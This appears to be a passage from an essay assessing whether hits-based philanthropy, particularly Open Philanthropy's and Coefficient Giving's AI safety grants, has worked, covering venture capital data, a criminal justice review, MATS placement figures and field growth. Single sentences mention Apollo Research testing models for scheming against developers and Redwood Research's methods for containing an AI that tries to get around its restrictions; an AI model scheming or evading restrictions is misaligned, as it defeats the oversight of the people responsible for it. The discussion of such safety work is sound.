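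Successes are also hard to recognise, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2040, and the grants cut this to 4%. They would have saved 80 million lives in expectation, making them one of the greatest hits in the history of philanthropy. But humanity would have had a 95% chance of surviving without the grants and a 96% chance with them, so its survival would be almost no evidence that the grants had worked.

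### Concentrated returns and missing failures

A funder that accepts long runs of failure needs its rare successes to be big enough to make up for them. Investors have the best records on this. Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture capital funds, shared its results since 1985 with Chris Dixon of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, reported that about 6% of the investments, with 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. Those investments returned roughly 32 times as much per dollar as the rest.

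*Venture capital is not even a home run business* (2016) covers 7,000 investments, around half of which returned less than the investors had paid. It also describes the first fund of the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, which started in 1972 with $7 million. Two of its 17 companies, Tandem and Genentech, brought in 90% of the returns, and six made no profit. The returns were therefore very unequal, but far fewer than nine in ten investments failed.

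Dixon also found that the best funds lost money on their investments more often than good funds did. They made up for it with their biggest winners, which returned almost 70 times the investment, compared with about 20 times at good funds. Bad funds also lost money often, so an investor who fails a lot may be excellent or terrible, and only the size of the winners shows which. These records cover only the funds that Horsley Bridge chose to back, so venture capital as a whole may have done worse.

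Philanthropy has nothing like these records. In 2012 Karnofsky complained that foundations published very little of substance about whether their work had any effect. The casebook of 100 foundation projects that he relied on also seemed to give foundations too much credit. For example, it implied that the Rockefeller Foundation's population research had slowed population growth, but he thought there were better explanations for the slowdown.

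Open Philanthropy later paid historians to look more closely. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists studies of a health care programme for homeless people, a campaign for drug safety laws and the passage of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform of 2010. Such studies can establish how much a foundation contributed to a law, which the casebook often failed to do. But a historian who starts with a law that passed won't come across the campaigns that failed, so these studies leave out failures, as the casebook did.

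### An attempt to count the hits

Peter Wildeford, an effective altruist who then used the surname Hurford, proposed a way around this problem in 2016. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* he worried that without good selection, hits-based giving would become "random giving" and do no better than the average project in each field. He would have liked to compare Open Philanthropy's grants with the Against Malaria Foundation, but he thought this could take decades and that nobody might ever know the value of reducing extinction risk.

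He therefore suggested starting with older foundations by taking the ten largest from 1975 to 2000, estimating the good done by their biggest hits, and dividing it by everything the foundations had spent. This addresses survivorship bias because the total spending includes the cost of every failure, even forgotten ones. Wildeford said he would be pretty convinced by hits-based giving if the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people.

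A volunteer took on the project in March 2017, and Wildeford and a colleague planned it in more detail. The volunteer would pick five large foreign aid funders that took a hits-based approach and five that relied more on evidence, then describe four grants from each. The descriptions would hide the funders' names as far as possible so that Wildeford and his colleague could rank the grants without favouring either approach. They expected the work to take 70 hours and raised the payment from $1,500 to $2,000.

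The new plan was fairer in one way but lacked the old one's best feature. Half of the 40 grants would be those that seemed likely to have had the most impact, so the volunteer would again be looking mainly at successes.

In August 2017 Wildeford reported that the data were too scarce for the count. Most of the biggest foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. Nobody seems to have completed the count since. Open Philanthropy's grants are easier to study because it publishes a database of them, which an outsider later used to examine another of its large bets.

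### An outside audit of criminal justice reform

Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to US criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021. It hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the work in 2015 and described the expansion largely as a "bet on Chloe", which fits Karnofsky's later advice to find strong leaders and trust them. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Nuño Sempere (2022) tried to estimate what the money had achieved.

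He assumed that $2 billion to $20 billion would buy a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the number of prisoners by between a quarter and three quarters, 5 to 50 years sooner than it would otherwise happen. After guessing how bad a year in prison is, he compared the cost of gaining a year of healthy life in four ways:

| Use of the money | Average cost per healthy year | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Reforming the whole system | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |
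| Closing Rikers, a large New York jail | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| Cash from GiveDirectly | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Nets from the Against Malaria Foundation | $245 | $90 to $800 |

The table shows corrected averages. Sempere first put the cost of reforming the whole system at $76,000 per healthy year, but commenters noticed that he had averaged costs per year instead of years per dollar. Suppose a $100 grant is equally likely to buy one healthy year or 100. The cost per year will be either $100 or $1, which averages $50.50. But the grant buys 50.5 years on average, at just under $2 each. Averaging the costs therefore makes any long shot look much worse than it is. Sempere added the correction within a week or so. It changed the estimate for the campaign to close Rikers from more than five times as expensive as GiveDirectly to about a fifth more expensive.

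After the correction, malaria nets were still about 33 times as cost-effective as reforming the whole system. Most of Sempere's inputs were guesses, and his main model left out both the money saved by holding fewer prisoners and any extra crime. But Open Philanthropy also rated the work below GiveWell's top charities. Cockburn said in a 2020 interview that Open Philanthropy valued it at about a quarter as much per dollar, though she believed the true values were closer to equal.

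*Evaluating large-scale movement building*, a reply to Sempere, objected that Open Philanthropy was still building a movement and that the benefits would come later. It proposed judging the programme by whether the movement was associated with public safety, and considered this the programme's main weakness. The objection is reasonable, but a funder could use it to excuse any field-building, including its AI grants, unless the funder also says when the benefits should appear.

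Open Philanthropy changed course, but slowly. In mid-2019 it wrote that GiveWell's charities were becoming harder to beat, which made criminal justice reform look less promising. It then gave the cause another $100 million, half of it to launch Just Impact, an independent organisation that took over the programme in 2021. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* calls the move "a valuable experiment" and says Open Philanthropy wanted the programme to maintain its successes. Sempere accepted that cutting off grantees abruptly could do real damage, but he thought Open Philanthropy had paid for two gradual exits when one would have been enough.

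This is some evidence that Open Philanthropy would leave a cause that was doing badly. It could tell that criminal justice reform was doing badly by comparing the results with GiveWell's. It has no such comparison for AI, so it could use another of Sempere's suggestions and let trusted advisers bet against it on whether its staff would later consider a grant worthwhile. The bets would measure only the staff's later opinion, but they would reward advisers for spotting a bad grant early.

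### How the field of AI safety has grown

The AI grants have almost certainly helped to build the field of AI safety. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of whom did technical research. The estimate omits some organisations, so the true number may be higher.

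Berger's favourite example is a training programme called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS. It began as a side project of students connected with Stanford University, and Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains around 100 at a time and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger repeated MATS's report that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. He also disclosed that his wife had joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

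MATS's surveys give some indication of how reliable that figure is. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total, responded to a survey. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The true figure would be about 36% if everyone who didn't respond had left the field, and about 90% if they had all stayed. When MATS analysed a later survey with 123 responses, it warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and advised treating the results as an upper bound on its impact.

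By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-written more than 150 papers. About 10% of its alumni had helped found organisations. If 80% of the fellows were still in the field, they would make up nearly a third of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate. That would be a remarkable return on a small first grant, even allowing for the much larger sums MATS has received since.

But a high placement rate doesn't show that MATS caused the placements, because a programme that accepts about one applicant in twenty picks people who would have had good prospects anyway. In the later survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, and 30 with strengthening their résumés. If a better résumé only helps a fellow beat another qualified candidate to the same job, the field doesn't grow. MATS ranks its applicants and keeps a waiting list, so it could compare the last people it accepted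 with the first it turned away, which would be closer to a trial than anything yet done on an AI safety grant.

Some MATS alumni report large effects. One said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming against their developers, would not exist without the program. The founder of another research group, Timaeus, thought similar research to the group's would probably have happened anyway, but more than a year later.

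### Money and headcount as measures of success

Spending has grown even faster than the field. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that is led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving and plans to do rigorous alignment research on a large scale.

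Coefficient Giving says its goal isn't to move money and treats the totals as a sign that it is finding many good opportunities. But spending is a cost, and if $1 billion a year reduces the danger no more than $168 million did, each dollar does only about a sixth as much good.

Manifund, which gives people budgets to make AI safety grants, counts later funding as a measure of success. In 2023 its grantmakers gave $143,000 to Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Manifund treated Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution as a price paid by an investor, and calculated that its own stake had grown 53 times, to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all such grants. But an investor who pays a high price for a company expects profits, and that expectation will eventually be tested by whether the company makes them. The grant reflects Coefficient Giving's opinion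 of work that Resolution has yet to do, and if that opinion is mistaken, the gain Manifund calculated will not represent a real success.

Other results come closer to reducing the danger. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists several, including Cybench, a set of tests for whether an AI model could help with cyberattacks, which is now a standard part of the checks done before models are released. Another grantee, Epoch AI, publishes data on AI progress that the British government has cited. Redwood Research pioneered ways to keep an AI system safe even if it is trying to get around its restrictions, and the UK's AI Security Institute now works on this too.

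Coefficient Giving presents these as evidence that philanthropy can "meaningfully reduce worst-case risks". They show that governments and AI companies find the work useful, which is harder to achieve than publishing papers. But a test like Cybench makes people safer only if it reveals a dangerous ability and someone then holds back the model or fixes the problem. The number of organisations using the test doesn't show how often this happens.

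Redwood also had a chance to show its value in a real emergency when OpenAI brought it in to help analyse the Hugging Face hack, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Berger told Smith that expertise of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". If companies changed their systems because of Redwood's findings and similar attacks then failed, that would be better evidence of reduced risk.

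### Hits with and without AI

Coefficient Giving has been inconsistent about whether its AI grants belong among its hits. It names three successes on its page explaining hits-based giving: David Baker's protein design, housing reform and campaigns to free hens from cages. Baker used AI methods, but his grants were not for AI safety. The page includes no AI safety grants among its successes or its disappointments.

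People can recognise the results of all three successes without sharing Coefficient Giving's views about the future. Baker won a Nobel Prize, California and New York City passed housing reforms, and more than 2,700 companies promised to stop using eggs from caged hens. Coefficient Giving estimates that these promises improve the lives of more than 250 million birds a year.

Berger counts AI as a success. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that early investments in housing and AI had brought "a surprisingly large return on investment". His 2025 letter lists AI safety among the organisation's five biggest wins. He describes the other four by their benefits: more than 100,000 lives saved, a malaria vaccine now protecting children, hundreds of thousands of future homes and better conditions for more than 3 billion farm animals. For AI, he writes that the grants "jumpstarted the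 field" and that grantees went on to do important research.

Berger was sceptical of this work at first but changed his mind as AI kept improving faster than he expected. He told Smith that the early bets had "aged really well". AI's progress does show that his colleagues chose an important subject early, but the subject would be just as important if every grant had failed, so this progress doesn't show whether the grants succeeded.

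If the aim of the AI grants was to create a field, they have produced a hit, but no one has yet shown that they have greatly reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Karnofsky's 2016 argument for adding qualified people to the field doesn't show this either, because adding people is worthwhile only if they eventually reduce the danger.

### Whether a larger field has made AI safer

Supporters of field-building argue that the early grants gave society a head start. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* accepts that the rise of chatbots drew many people to the subject, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate effort. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, more than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their career choice. The survey couldn't include people who took part in such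 projects and then left the field, and some respondents might have entered the field without them.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many people now joining large safety organisations would do more good by recruiting and training others. Suppose a researcher spends a year persuading three people to work on AI safety for ten years each. The field loses a year of the researcher's work and gains 30 years if the recruits would never have joined otherwise, but only three years if they would all have joined a year later anyway.

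The gain also depends on how soon AI overtakes top experts. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects this by 2028 and would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Another replied that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research, so beginners could still be useful in areas such as policy. If so, the number of papers that MATS fellows write is a poor measure of their value.

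A larger field can also find out things that its funder didn't expect. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. In the other, the think tank RAND found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. A funder that paid people only to agree with it would not have got RAND's finding, and governments are better off with both papers than with neither.

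One argument that field-building sped up AI is that the companies building the most powerful systems also hire safety researchers, some of whom end up improving those systems. In its 2024 report, MATS listed three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them described jobs at Anthropic that involved pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. This is a small number, but it doesn't include people whose safety research made a company's products more attractive. Berger and Oehlsen themselves write that better safety can make a technology more useful and help the public accept it. They consider this a benefit, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could consider it a harm.

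When Open Philanthropy made many of these grants, it did not know whether faster AI progress would be good or bad. Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser, who wrote in 2020 that it might help by making countries richer and more cooperative, or might leave too little time to solve the safety problems. Open Philanthropy responded by funding people who disagreed with each other and letting them pursue their own ideas. This was a sensible way to learn more, but it also meant paying for some work that would be harmful if other grantees were right.

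Defenders of field-building can answer that each newcomer makes more difference in safety because it is by far the smaller field. Suppose 50,000 people are building advanced AI and 1,100 are working to make it safe. If a programme trains 100 people, of whom 80 go into safety and 10 help build AI, the safety field grows by about 7% and the number of people building AI grows by 0.02%.

This is a good answer if newcomers are roughly equal in ability, but a weaker one if a few exceptional people make most of the progress, as Karnofsky believed a few exceptional grants did most of the good. One brilliant engineer could then speed up AI more than dozens of ordinary safety researchers could offset, or one brilliant safety researcher could justify the whole programme. A survey of where alumni work would miss either effect, because it would count each of them as one person.
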